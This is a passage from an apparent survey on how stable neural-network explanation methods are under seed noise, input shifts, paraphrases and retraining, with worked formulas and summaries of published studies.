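Ten runs give 45 pairs but only ten independent results. One odd run lowers nine of the 45 scores, so a confidence interval that treats the pairs as independent will be too narrow. A bootstrap should resample the runs rather than the pairs. The tester draws ten runs with replacement from the original ten, recalculates the mean agreement, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of these means forms the interval. Mahale resampled 7,561 circuits 10,000 times rather than resampling the 28.6 million pairs.

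This method fails with very few runs. A resample often contains the same run twice, and a run agrees perfectly with its own copy, which inflates the measured agreement. With three runs, an average of one third of the pairs in a resample are copies of the same run. Mahale found the intervals unusable for groups of two to five circuits and reported those estimates without intervals. Leaving out the copied pairs removes the inflation, but three runs still provide little information about how different a fourth might be.

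Nogueira and colleagues simulated feature selections whose true stability was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. Their estimates generally came within 0.05 of the true value with about ten runs and within 0.01 with about 100. They caution against treating this as a general rule. To test whether one method is more stable than another, they divide the difference between the two stability estimates by its standard error. A confidence interval reflects only the kind of variation included in the runs, so running 100 seeds on one prompt does not measure stability on other prompts.

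More runs can also make the explanation itself more reliable, if the researcher averages them. If *ρ*₁ is the reliability of one run, measured by the ICC, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *K* runs:

*ρ*ₖ = *Kρ*₁ / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*₁)

If a single run of a method has a reliability of 0.2, averaging 8 runs raises the reliability to 0.67, and reaching 0.9 takes 36 runs. If single runs are pure noise, the reliability stays at 0 however many runs the researcher averages.

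Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho*, propose a different formula for averaged rankings, 1 − (1 − *S*)/*K*, where *S* is the expected mean pairwise rank correlation of single runs and *K* is the number of rankings averaged. This formula needs care because it gives a stability of 0.9 for ten random rankings. Averaging random rankings moves every item towards the middle rank, so the averages barely change from one set of runs to the next, but they don't show which items matter.

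### When a correction for seed noise fails

Seed noise also hides agreement between different methods. Suppose the scores from two attribution methods correlate at 0.4, and each method has a reliability of 0.5. Spearman's correction, published in 1904, estimates the correlation that would remain if the noise averaged out:

*r*(corrected) = *r*(observed) / √(*ρ*₁*ρ*₂) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

Here *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the reliabilities of the two methods. If both had been estimated at 0.05, the formula would have given 8, although no correlation can exceed 1.

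Li and Ni found that this happens with real data. They compared two scores for how difficult a classifier finds each training image, one based on early errors and the other on fluctuations in its confidence during training. Using two training seeds, they applied the correction to each of 100 image classes. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value for 70 classes and reached a magnitude of about 24,000.

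Li and Ni prove that, even with separate seeds for the correlation and the reliabilities, the expected squared error is infinite under conditions that ordinary bell-shaped noise satisfies. An estimated reliability can be arbitrarily close to zero, and dividing by it produces errors large enough to make the average squared error infinite, even if they are rare.

Their alternative corrects the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero. It then divides by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which keeps the correction small. In simulations with 50 items, three runs and a reliability of 0.2, the rule left the correlation uncorrected 87 per cent of the time. With 500 items, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. Another method had a smaller error when the true correlation was 0.8.

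The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent. Two scores from the same training run are affected by the same chance variation, and in Li and Ni's data their errors correlated at 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 inflated the estimate by 0.15. Li and Ni therefore took the two scores from different seeds, and across all 50,000 images their rule raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88.

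A corrected correlation estimates how closely two methods would agree if their explanations were averaged over many seeds. An explanation from a single run still contains the noise, so a stability test should report the uncorrected agreement between runs.

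## Changing the input: constant shifts and paraphrases

Most changes to an input might also change what the model computes, so it is hard to tell whether the explanation method is to blame for an unstable explanation. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* by adding the same list of numbers to every image in a dataset and adjusting the network to cancel the shift. The network's activations and output stayed exactly the same, so any change in the explanation had to come from the method. The term "input invariance" comes from their paper.

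### A shift that the network cancels

A neuron in the first layer of a network multiplies its inputs *x* by weights *w* and adds a number called the bias:

*z* = *w*·*x* + *b*₁

Suppose someone adds a constant list of numbers *m* to every input. To cancel this shift, they give the neuron a new bias:

*b*₂ = *b*₁ − *w*·*m*

For the shifted input, the neuron then computes

*w*·(*x* + *m*) + *b*₂ = *w*·*x* + *w*·*m* + *b*₁ − *w*·*m* = *w*·*x* + *b*₁

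which is the same value as before. With this correction in every first-layer neuron, the later layers receive the same numbers and produce the same output. The gradient (the slope of the output for each input) also stays the same. The shift is comparable to a change of file format. One program might store black as 0 and white as 1, and another might store black as −1 and white as 0, but the picture is the same.

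For example, suppose a network has two input pixels and a single neuron, with weights (2, 1) and bias 0. The input (0.5, 1) is a grey pixel and a white pixel, and the output is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. A shift of (−1, −1) changes the input to (−0.5, 0). The corrected bias is 0 − (−2 − 1) = 3, so the output is still 2 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0 + 3 = 2.

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 0) |
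| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline at the data minimum | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Gradient times input, an attribution method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, fails the test. Before the shift, the two pixels have equal scores. Afterwards, the grey pixel has a negative score and the white pixel has a score of zero.

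For a single linear neuron, integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a zero baseline, that distance changes when the pixel values shift, so this version fails too. If the baseline is instead the data minimum (black), it moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −1) along with the images, so the distances and scores stay the same.

### Results on handwritten digits

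Kindermans and colleagues tested a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The original and corrected networks both classified 98.3 per cent of the images correctly. One shift lowered every pixel by 1, and another added a chequered pattern.

| Method | Same shift for every pixel | Chequered shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | Unchanged | Unchanged |
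| PatternAttribution | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Unchanged | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Changed | Changed |
| Gradient times input | Changed | Changed |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Changed | Changed |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network, and PatternNet estimates which input patterns excite each neuron. Kindermans and colleagues tested the methods in the first row only with the uniform shift, but their argument covers both shifts, since these methods depend on quantities that no constant shift affects. PatternAttribution computes its own reference point from how the inputs and a neuron's output vary together across the data, which a constant shift doesn't change either. SmoothGrad, which averages another method's results over noisy copies of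 the input, passed if that method passed and failed otherwise.

The black baseline failed the chequered test because it was a uniform image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. Subtracting a uniform image cannot remove a chequered pattern, so the squares appeared in the attribution.

Kindermans and colleagues then showed that someone could plant a picture of their choice. To make gradient times input produce a chosen attribution *s* for an image *x*, they solved gradient × (*x* + *m*) = *s* for the shift, pixel by pixel:

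*m* = *s* / gradient − *x*

In the two-pixel example, the target (0, 5) requires a shift of (0/2 − 0.5, 5/1 − 1) = (−0.5, 4). The shifted input is (0, 5), and the corrected bias of −3 keeps the output at 2, but gradient times input now gives (0, 5). Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the target and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the attributions from gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline, but not in those from PatternAttribution.

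Passing the test is weak evidence in a method's favour. The gradient of the two-pixel network is (2, 1) for every input, so it passes without distinguishing one image from another.

### The baseline as part of the question

A defender of integrated gradients can reply that the shift changed which comparison the attribution explains. The zero baseline is a black image before the shift and a white one after it. In the two-pixel example, the network outputs 0 for two black pixels and 3 for two white ones. The first attribution, (1, 1), correctly explains why the output is 2 higher than for black, and the second, (−1, 0), correctly explains why it is 1 lower than for white.

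Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, develop this view for Shapley values by treating an attribution as a contrast between the input and one or more reference inputs. In one of their examples, a model recommends applicants for a removals job only if they are male and good at lifting. KernelSHAP, a common way to calculate Shapley values, compares a successful applicant with the applicants in the data, of whom 90 per cent are male and half are good lifters. It gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting. An older method called IME treats all combinations of the two traits as equally likely, and gives each trait 0.375. Being male scores higher under IME because it distinguishes the applicant from half of the hypothetical applicants, but from only 10 per cent of the real ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) phrases the question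 such scores answer as "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", where *r* is a reference input.

On this view, a fair shift test must move the baseline along with the input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state this as an axiom. If someone changes the units or zero point of an input and adjusts the model and baseline to match, the attributions should stay the same. They use temperature as an example. Suppose a model's score is twice the temperature in Celsius, and the temperature is 10°C. With a baseline of 0°C, the attribution is 20. In Fahrenheit, the temperature is 50°F and the matching baseline is 32°F, so the attribution is still 20. An analyst who leaves the baseline at zero will get 55.6, because 0°F is much colder than 0°C.

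Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, applied the same idea to the test by Kindermans and colleagues. Tan reported that when the zero baseline was shifted by the same amount as the image, integrated gradients passed the test for a uniform shift but still failed it for a cross-shaped one. That failure cannot occur in a fully connected network with the bias correction, because the distance from baseline to image is (*x* + *m*) − (*x*₀ + *m*) = *x* − *x*₀ for any shift *m*, and the gradients along the path are also unchanged. The planted cat would vanish for the same reason. A convolutional network is different because each filter uses one bias at every position, so it cannot cancel a shift that varies across the image.

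Moving the baseline with the data lets a method pass the shift test, but it doesn't determine which baseline to use. Tan proposes the input for which the model's class probabilities are as even as possible, reasoning that it contains no information for the model. This baseline moves with the data automatically because its definition depends only on the model's output. However, a large network may give even probabilities for many different inputs, and the search for one may find a different input depending on where it starts.

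Other proposals use several baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes methods that average integrated gradients over examples from the data, build a set of baselines by sampling, or weight candidate baselines by suitability. Baselines taken from the data also move with the shift. Averaging reduces the influence of any single baseline, but it explains why the output differs from the average output, which may not be what the user wants to know. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) argues that the application must determine the choice of baseline. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) similarly treats three ways of choosing reference cases as correct for different questions.

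The reply defends integrated gradients as a method, but it doesn't protect a user who leaves the baseline at zero without thinking about what zero means. For that user, a change in preprocessing changes what the input is compared with, without any warning. Kindermans and colleagues add that a person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but might not notice a similar error in audio or text. The simplest protection is to report the baseline as "a black image" rather than as "0". Gradient times input has no stated baseline, so its users can use the same defense only if they first say that they are comparing the input with zero.

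### Paraphrasing a text

Rewording a sentence may change the model's reasoning, because no bias correction guarantees that the model treats both versions the same way. The tester writes several paraphrases of each text, or adds sentences that are irrelevant to the task, and must then discard the versions that change the meaning or the model's output. The tester reruns the explanation method on the remaining versions and compares the results with the original explanation.

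Automatic synonym replacement can change a text's meaning, so the check on meaning is necessary. Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, replaced words using public lists of synonyms. In one example, "artful intelligent film" became "disingenous sound film". The new version is less complimentary, so it would be reasonable for a model that judges whether reviews are positive to process it differently.

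A language model can write better paraphrases, but they also need checking. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studies whom or what language models choose to protect, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite 285 prompts. Each rewrite had to keep the original's meaning and task constraints, read as natural English and differ substantially in wording. Of the 285 rewrites, 262 met these requirements. The researchers also read 50 paraphrases and found no change of meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

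The check on output has to cover each text separately, because equal accuracy doesn't show that the model gave the same answer to any particular question. Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that language models' accuracy stayed fairly stable under natural paraphrases while many individual answers changed.

Paraphrases with the same answer are not always enough for a consistency test. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave the model Llama-3.2-3B five wordings of an instruction to count repeated items, where the correct answer was 10.

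| Wording | Number decoded before layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "List first" | 8 | 8 |
| "Simple" | 8 | 8 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |

The middle column gives the number that the researchers could read from the model's activations entering layer 26. The five wordings make ten pairs, only two of which have matching answers. In one of those two pairs, "how many" and "tally", the activations differ, so an explanation that changed between the wordings could be accurate for both.

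Comparing attributions also requires units that exist in both texts. If a customer's "refund" becomes "money back", a word-by-word comparison will count a change even if the model treats the two phrases alike. The tester can instead add up the scores within matching phrases, sentences or turns of a conversation and compare the totals. If the method has a random step, rerunning it on the unchanged text with different seeds shows how much disagreement is due to the seed. Only disagreement beyond that level can be an effect of the paraphrase.

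### Scoring agreement across paraphrases

Barez and colleagues propose a paraphrase consistency score for claims about a model's internal components. They measure the effect *s* of a component by replacing its activations with reference values and recording how far the model's performance falls. For each input, the score over its paraphrases is

1 − Var(*s*) / E[*s*²]

where Var is the variance and E the average. The final score is the average over all inputs.

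Suppose a component has effects of 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0 on three paraphrases. The mean is 0.8, the variance is (0 + 0.04 + 0.04)/3 = 0.027, and the average square is (0.64 + 0.36 + 1)/3 = 0.667. The score is therefore 1 − 0.027/0.667 = 0.96. If all three effects are 0.001, the variance is zero and the score is 1, even though the component does almost nothing, so researchers should report the average effect next to the score.

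The score equals the squared mean effect divided by the mean squared effect, which makes intermediate values easier to interpret. If a component has the same effect on some paraphrases and none on the others, its score is the fraction of paraphrases it affects. For example, a component that affects two of three paraphrases equally and has no effect on the third scores 0.67.

With few paraphrases, chance can also produce a fairly high score. If the effects are pure noise, equally likely to be positive or negative, the expected score is 1 divided by the number of paraphrases. With three paraphrases, that is 0.33, so a component that scores 0.4 is barely above chance. With 20 paraphrases, it is 0.05.

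The relative stability measures of Agarwal and colleagues, where high values mean low stability, compare the change in an explanation with the change in the model's raw output or activations. A third version divides by the relative change in the input instead:

‖(*e* − *e*′) / *e*‖ ÷ ‖(*x* − *x*′) / *x*‖

where *e* and *e*′ are the explanations of the inputs *x* and *x*′.

Suppose an explanation changes by 20 per cent when the input changes by 1 per cent, the activations by 40 per cent and the raw output by 0.1. The input, activation and output values are then 20, 0.5 and 2. The explanation changed far more than the input but less than the activations. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the input value cannot exceed the activation value multiplied by a constant, which reflects how strongly the network amplifies changes in its input. A high input value with a low activation value therefore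 suggests that the model itself is sensitive to changes in its input.

The three values are on different scales, so testers should compare methods on one value at a time. Relative changes also exaggerate differences in tiny scores. If a word's score rises from 0.001 to 0.011, the relative change is 10, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 in the most important word's score is a relative change of only 0.5.

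Agarwal and colleagues applied the measures to data on credit, bail and income, using 100 test cases from each dataset and 50 altered copies of each case. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the activation and output measures, by 12.7 per cent on average. Its averaging smooths out differences between neighbouring inputs, so this result doesn't show that SmoothGrad is more faithful.

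These tests used tables of numbers, where small changes are easy to define. The activation and output versions are more practical for paraphrases, because there is no obvious way to express the difference between two sentences as a percentage.

### Experiments on language models

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, studied how paraphrasing affects SHAP attributions. They used three small language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and replaced words with synonyms at a rate of 20 per cent. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between the attributions for pairs of texts with the same label. On SST-2 test sentences, the score fell from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT (*p* = 0.021), from 0.200 to 0.179 for RoBERTa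 and from 0.006 to 0.005 for DistilBERT. They concluded that paraphrasing makes explanations less stable.

The score cannot support that conclusion because it never compares a text with its own paraphrase. Accurate explanations of two positive reviews, "Great fun" and "The acting is superb", will highlight different words, so their similarity will be low even before paraphrasing. A test of stability would compare "Great fun" with "Terrific fun". The score could stay near 0.1 even if paraphrasing left each review's attributions unchanged, and the attributions could all change in similar ways without lowering it. The published procedure also has no step for removing synonyms that change the meaning.

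Marjanović and colleagues had earlier compared attributions directly, altering 5 per cent of the words in a text and correlating the new attributions with the original ones for five language models and four gradient-based methods. Synonyms and typing errors changed the attributions little, while blank tokens and "leetspeak", which swaps letters for digits, generally changed them more. The synonym test was mild because only about 16 per cent of the words in one dataset had a usable synonym.

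Integrated gradients gave the most stable attributions on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, but SmoothGrad was more stable than integrated gradients on GPT-2 and OPT. The input changes that altered the attributions most also tended to lower the models' accuracy. Marjanović and colleagues therefore suggest that an unstable attribution can indicate a problem with the model. This is plausible when the model's output changes too.

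In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, together with passages of text. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered the passages and kept only cases where the answer or the most likely next token stayed the same. They compared three methods that score whole parts of a prompt. One uses the model's attention weights. Another, perturbation, deletes each part and measures the effect. The third, their own method RISE, estimates how much information each part adds beyond what the rest provides.

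| Method | Rank correlation | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 |

Perturbation was the most stable method by rank correlation, but one example suggests that this is because the question dominates its scores. It gave the question 92 per cent of the credit, one passage 8 per cent and everything else nothing. GPT-2 can't answer without the question, so deleting it has a large effect whatever the passages say. The explanation correctly describes the effect of deleting the question, but it is little help to a user who wants to know which passage the answer came from.

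The overlap figures are hard to interpret because the example prompt had only five parts. If duplication raised the number to six, two random selections of five would share 83 per cent of their items on average.

Sengupta and colleagues defend the low rank correlation of RISE by arguing that the method is designed to move credit away from repeated material. This could be true, but it needs support from a separate test of faithfulness. In their test on 30 prompts, they compared the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked parts. RISE and perturbation had the same average result, 3.79, with a spread of 5.48, so the test gives no reason to prefer RISE's ranking.

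Duplicating a passage can also change the effect of deleting it. If only one passage contains the answer, deleting it makes the model fail, but if the prompt contains two copies, deleting either one has little effect. An accurate deletion score should therefore fall after duplication. Sengupta and colleagues note that in the idealised version of RISE, both copies get a score of zero, even though the answer depends on what they contain. To test whether the model relies on the information, a tester should delete all copies together and compare the effect with that of deleting the passage from the original prompt.

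*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) reports a larger loss of agreement. It tests a method for finding the turns in a conversation that led a model to give an unsafe answer. The researchers paraphrased every user turn and left the assistant's turns unchanged. Unlike most tests of attributions, this one had labelled evidence to compare with. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of its selections that were right with the share of the evidence it found, fell by 15 points, from 61.9 to 46.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the fall, 8.9 to 21.5 points). The average rank correlation between the original and new turn scores was only 0.42.

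The fall in F1 is more informative than the correlation because it shows that the attributions matched the labels less well after paraphrasing, in addition to differing from the original attributions. But the labels describe the original conversations, and the assistant's replies were kept fixed even though the model might not have given them in response to the new wording. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect a real change in which turns mattered.

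A prompt's wording can also change which explanation method appears more faithful. *ICE* (2026) compared attention-based and gradient-based attributions for GPT-2 using a faithfulness score called the win rate. Attention scored higher than the gradient with a standard prompt for classifying SST-2 reviews (72.7 per cent against 62.0), but lower with a shorter prompt (43.4 against 55.2). In three of four datasets, at least one change of wording reversed which method scored higher.

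The model's behaviour varied across the prompts in these comparisons. GPT-2's accuracy on SST-2 was 52 per cent with the standard prompt, close to chance for two labels, and as high as 74 per cent with other wordings. The reversals show that a faithfulness ranking from one prompt may not apply to another, but they don't show that either method is unstable when the model behaves the same way across prompts.

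## Retraining the model with another seed

After a routine retraining, a model may make the same predictions as before but come with different explanations. Even for claims about the training procedure, which retraining tests fairly, comparing two runs directly shows little, because the runs may differ in accuracy, in their answers or in the random steps of the explanation method. Researchers therefore remove these differences before comparing:

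1. Train many models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed.
2. Keep the models with equivalent accuracy.
3. Keep the inputs that all these models label the same way.
4. Explain the labels with a method that has no random step.
5. Measure how closely the explanations agree.

The accuracy filter rules out disagreement caused by a training run that went badly. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, compare the best and worst models they keep, with accuracies *a* and *b*, by calculating

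*z* = |*a* − *b*| / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*t*)

where *p* is the average of the two accuracies and *t* is the number of test texts. They call the models equivalent if *z* is at most 1.96. With 1,000 test texts and accuracies near 96 per cent, this allows a gap of about 1.2 percentage points. With only 100 texts, it would allow nearly 4 points.

The agreement filter ensures that the compared explanations are all for the same answer. It also removes difficult inputs, because a hundred models seldom all give the same answer on a borderline case. The results therefore provide little evidence about the cases where a user may most want an explanation. Using a deterministic explanation method rules out the method's own seed as a cause of disagreement.

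These filters check only the predicted labels on the test set, so models that pass them can still differ functionally. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-token probabilities across language models trained with different seeds. The models became more alike early in training and then grew apart. Larger models later converged again, but smaller ones did not.

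### Two initialisations of a text classifier

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this kind in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, using four pretrained language models and four datasets. For each combination, they trained two classifiers that started from the same pretrained encoder (the part that turns text into activations) but had different initial weights in the layers on top. They compared the top quarter of tokens in each explanation, only on texts where both classifiers made the same prediction. They also compared the first classifier with a copy whose top layers had random weights.

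The table gives the average Jaccard index over the 16 combinations, in per cent.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and randomised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

Two random selections of a quarter of the tokens would score about 14 per cent, so the trained classifiers agreed far more than expected by chance. Even the lowest figure, 56 per cent, means they shared about 72 per cent of their top tokens. The second column is more worrying because, for the gradient, randomising the top layers changed the explanation no more than retraining did. Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished the two cases. However, the randomised copy kept the trained classifier's encoder, which may account for much of the overlap.

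Zafar and colleagues treated the trained pairs as functionally equivalent because they agreed on the vast majority of predictions, and concluded that the methods had failed a test of implementation invariance. But integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance, so its low overlap indicates, numerical error aside, that the classifiers computed different functions of their token representations. KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad also use random sampling, which could have caused some of their disagreement.

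### Two hundred models per setting

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) applied the full procedure on a larger scale. They fine-tuned 200 models for each setting, using RoBERTa for English texts and CamemBERT for French ones. The seed determined the order of the training texts, the neurons switched off at random during training, and the initial weights of the classification layer. They selected models whose accuracies did not differ significantly, kept the texts that all these models labelled the same way, and explained the labels with layer-wise relevance propagation.

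Stability here is the average correlation between each model's scores for a text and the mean scores of all the other selected models. It is higher than the typical correlation between two models because averaging the others' scores removes noise. If every pair correlates at *r*, each model correlates with the average of many others at about √*r*, so a stability of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two individual models.

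Their first experiment tested the effect of context. They wrote 10,000 ten-word sentences, each containing either "John" or "James", and trained models to tell the two classes apart. A second dataset contained the same sentences with their words shuffled. For each dataset, they selected 100 models with perfect test accuracy and compared the models' explanations of 80 texts. Stability was almost perfect for the ordinary sentences, where only the name got a high score. It was slightly lower for the shuffled sentences, and the difference was significant for all but one text.

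The second experiment replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the presence or absence of "John" separated the classes. Stability fell to about 0.7 for the texts without "John". An attribution can only score words that are present, so it cannot show that the model responded to a missing name. The remaining agreement is not evidence of a shared clue, because on average the highest scores seemed to go to words at the start and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

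The third experiment compared two realistic tasks. One set of models sorted abstracts into astrophysics and number theory with 99.8 per cent accuracy, and another sorted French press articles into news and opinion with about 96 per cent. Stability differed more between these tasks than between contexts or classes. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts contain more distinctive vocabulary, while separating news from opinion depends more on how words relate. But the tasks also differed in language, pretrained model and text length (about 148 tokens against 339), so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the gap in stability.

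### Different models or a noisy method

If explanations disagree after retraining, the models may compute their answers differently, or the explanation method may be noisy. Running the method several times on one fixed model helps separate these possibilities by showing how much disagreement the method causes by itself.

The most informative design runs the method several times on every model. Suppose a tester trains ten models and runs a method with five seeds on each. Let *V*(method) be the variance of a word's score between runs on the same model, and *V*(model) the variance due to real differences between the models. If each model's scores are averaged over *R* independent runs, the variance of these averages is

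*V*(averages) = *V*(model) + *V*(method)/*R*

Suppose the score for "refund" has a variance of 0.040 between runs on the same model, and the ten models' five-run averages have a variance of 0.030. The variance due to the models is then 0.030 − 0.040/5 = 0.022. A tester who ran the method only once per model would see a variance of about 0.022 + 0.040 = 0.062, and might attribute all of it to retraining, although the models account for only about a third.

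Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a simpler version of this design in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They varied the model's seed with the explanation method's settings fixed, then varied the method's seed with the model fixed. The method's seed selected 100 background cases, whose values SHAP uses to fill in hidden inputs. Changing the model generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, while changing the background sample caused more on two datasets with about 45,000 cases each.

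Randomness in the explanation method can change the main reason given for a decision. With one neural network trained on the larger credit dataset, two runs of the method on the same model and applicant disagreed about the most important input 42.9 per cent of the time. If a lender saw that much disagreement after retraining, it would not be evidence that the new model weighed the inputs differently.

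Hwang and colleagues did not run every method seed on every model, so their comparison between models may include errors that a particular background sample caused in only some of them. For the dataset with 16 inputs, SHAP also sampled combinations of inputs, and the seed did not control this sampling.

The relative effects of the model's seed and the explanation method's seed differ between applications. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared five model seeds with five method seeds for models of student performance. Changing the model's seed caused much more variation in the importance scores than changing the method's seed.

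In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed trained a simple classifier to guess which of two models had produced an explanation. For networks trained on handwritten digits with different seeds, the classifier was right about 97 to 98 per cent of the time. They converted such results into a consistency score, where 100 per cent means that the classifier does no better than guessing. Deep networks averaged about 33 per cent. Support vector machines provide a check, because their training problem has essentially one best solution and they barely change under retraining. They scored 94 per cent, which suggests that the networks themselves differed. However, the classifier can exploit small but systematic differences, so a score of 33 per cent doesn't mean that the explanations shared only a third of their important pixels.

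A deterministic explanation method gives the same result every time it is run on the same model and input, so repeated runs can't rule out the method as the source of differences between models' explanations. Layer-wise relevance propagation violates implementation invariance, so the study of 200 models rules out random noise in the method, but not differences that come only from how each network implements its function. A tester could check for these by deleting the top words in each model's explanation from the input and measuring the effect on both models. If the models rely on different words, each should be affected more by losing the top words from its own explanation.

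Bogaert and colleagues found that explanations became more stable when they trained only the classification layer and left the pretrained encoder unchanged. For one 51-word text, the top-seven lists from 100 such models contained only ten different words in total. When they also trained the encoder, most of the words in the text appeared in at least one model's top seven. Both cases used the same explanation method, so the extra variation came from changes in the encoder, although some of those changes may have affected the scores more than the models' decisions.

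An explanation averaged over many models can fit none of them, as with the lender's two income models. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) refitted a published biomarker workflow on 20 resamples of its patients and averaged the gene rankings. The closest model shared only 23 of the top 50 genes in the average, and none of the 50 appeared in every model's list. The rankings still disagreed when the same patients were explained each time, so the disagreement came from differences between the models, not the patients being explained.

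### Whether internal components recur

Researchers also retrain models to see whether the same internal components appear again. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared the activations of every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had a counterpart that consistently responded to the same inputs.

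Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five models through training. They counted a neuron as universal if its highest correlation with any neuron in another model was more than 0.5 above its highest correlation with any neuron in a randomly rotated version of that model's layer. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74 per cent at 100,000 training steps to 5.71 per cent at 300,000. At 300,000 steps, a threshold of 0.4 would have given 11.33 per cent and a threshold of 0.6, 2.41 per cent.

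Despite these low percentages, the remaining neurons may still do related work. One model may use several neurons for what another does with one, and a neuron-by-neuron comparison misses this. Li and Ni also found that their image classifiers seemed unrelated until they aligned the coordinates of the activations.

Researchers can compare attention heads by their attention patterns, the weights they give to the tokens in a text, which don't depend on the coordinates of the activations. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 model designs, with 50 seeds for each of the smaller designs and five for the largest. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another model, using the cosine similarity of their attention patterns. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70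 in the fifth. AdamW, a training algorithm that limits the growth of weights, made heads more stable in the deeper models with almost no change in predictive performance.

Some of the 0.70 similarity would appear even between unrelated heads, because attention weights are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself. Choosing the best match raises the score further. Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads. But they measured it with a different similarity score, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

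*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examined heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models. Across seeds, these heads tended to emerge at about the same time, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the network varied considerably.

Direct interventions give the clearest evidence that retrained models can compute differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) released 45 new training runs of Pythia models, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten runs of the 160-million-parameter version on indirect-object identification, a task in which the model should continue "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

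For each prompt, they ran the model on a second prompt with a different answer and copied the outputs of selected heads into the first run. If the model then preferred the second prompt's answer, those heads carried the information needed to choose it. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if copying its outputs had this effect on more than 90 per cent of 1,000 prompt pairs.

| Smallest sufficient set | Number of training runs |
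|---|---|
| 1 head | 2 |
| 2 heads | 4 |
| 3 heads | 3 |
| 5 heads (smallest found) | 1 |

All ten models were 91 to 99 per cent accurate. The number of heads depends on the 90 per cent threshold, but the underlying differences were large. The best single head succeeded on 99.4 per cent of prompts in one model and 23.6 per cent in another. He and colleagues tested every head in every model on the same prompts, so neither a random search nor a different sample of prompts can explain this gap. Sampling can matter in less careful tests. When they judged sets of heads on 100 sampled prompts, they accepted 38 per cent of false claims of sufficiency when the true success rate was within two points of the threshold.

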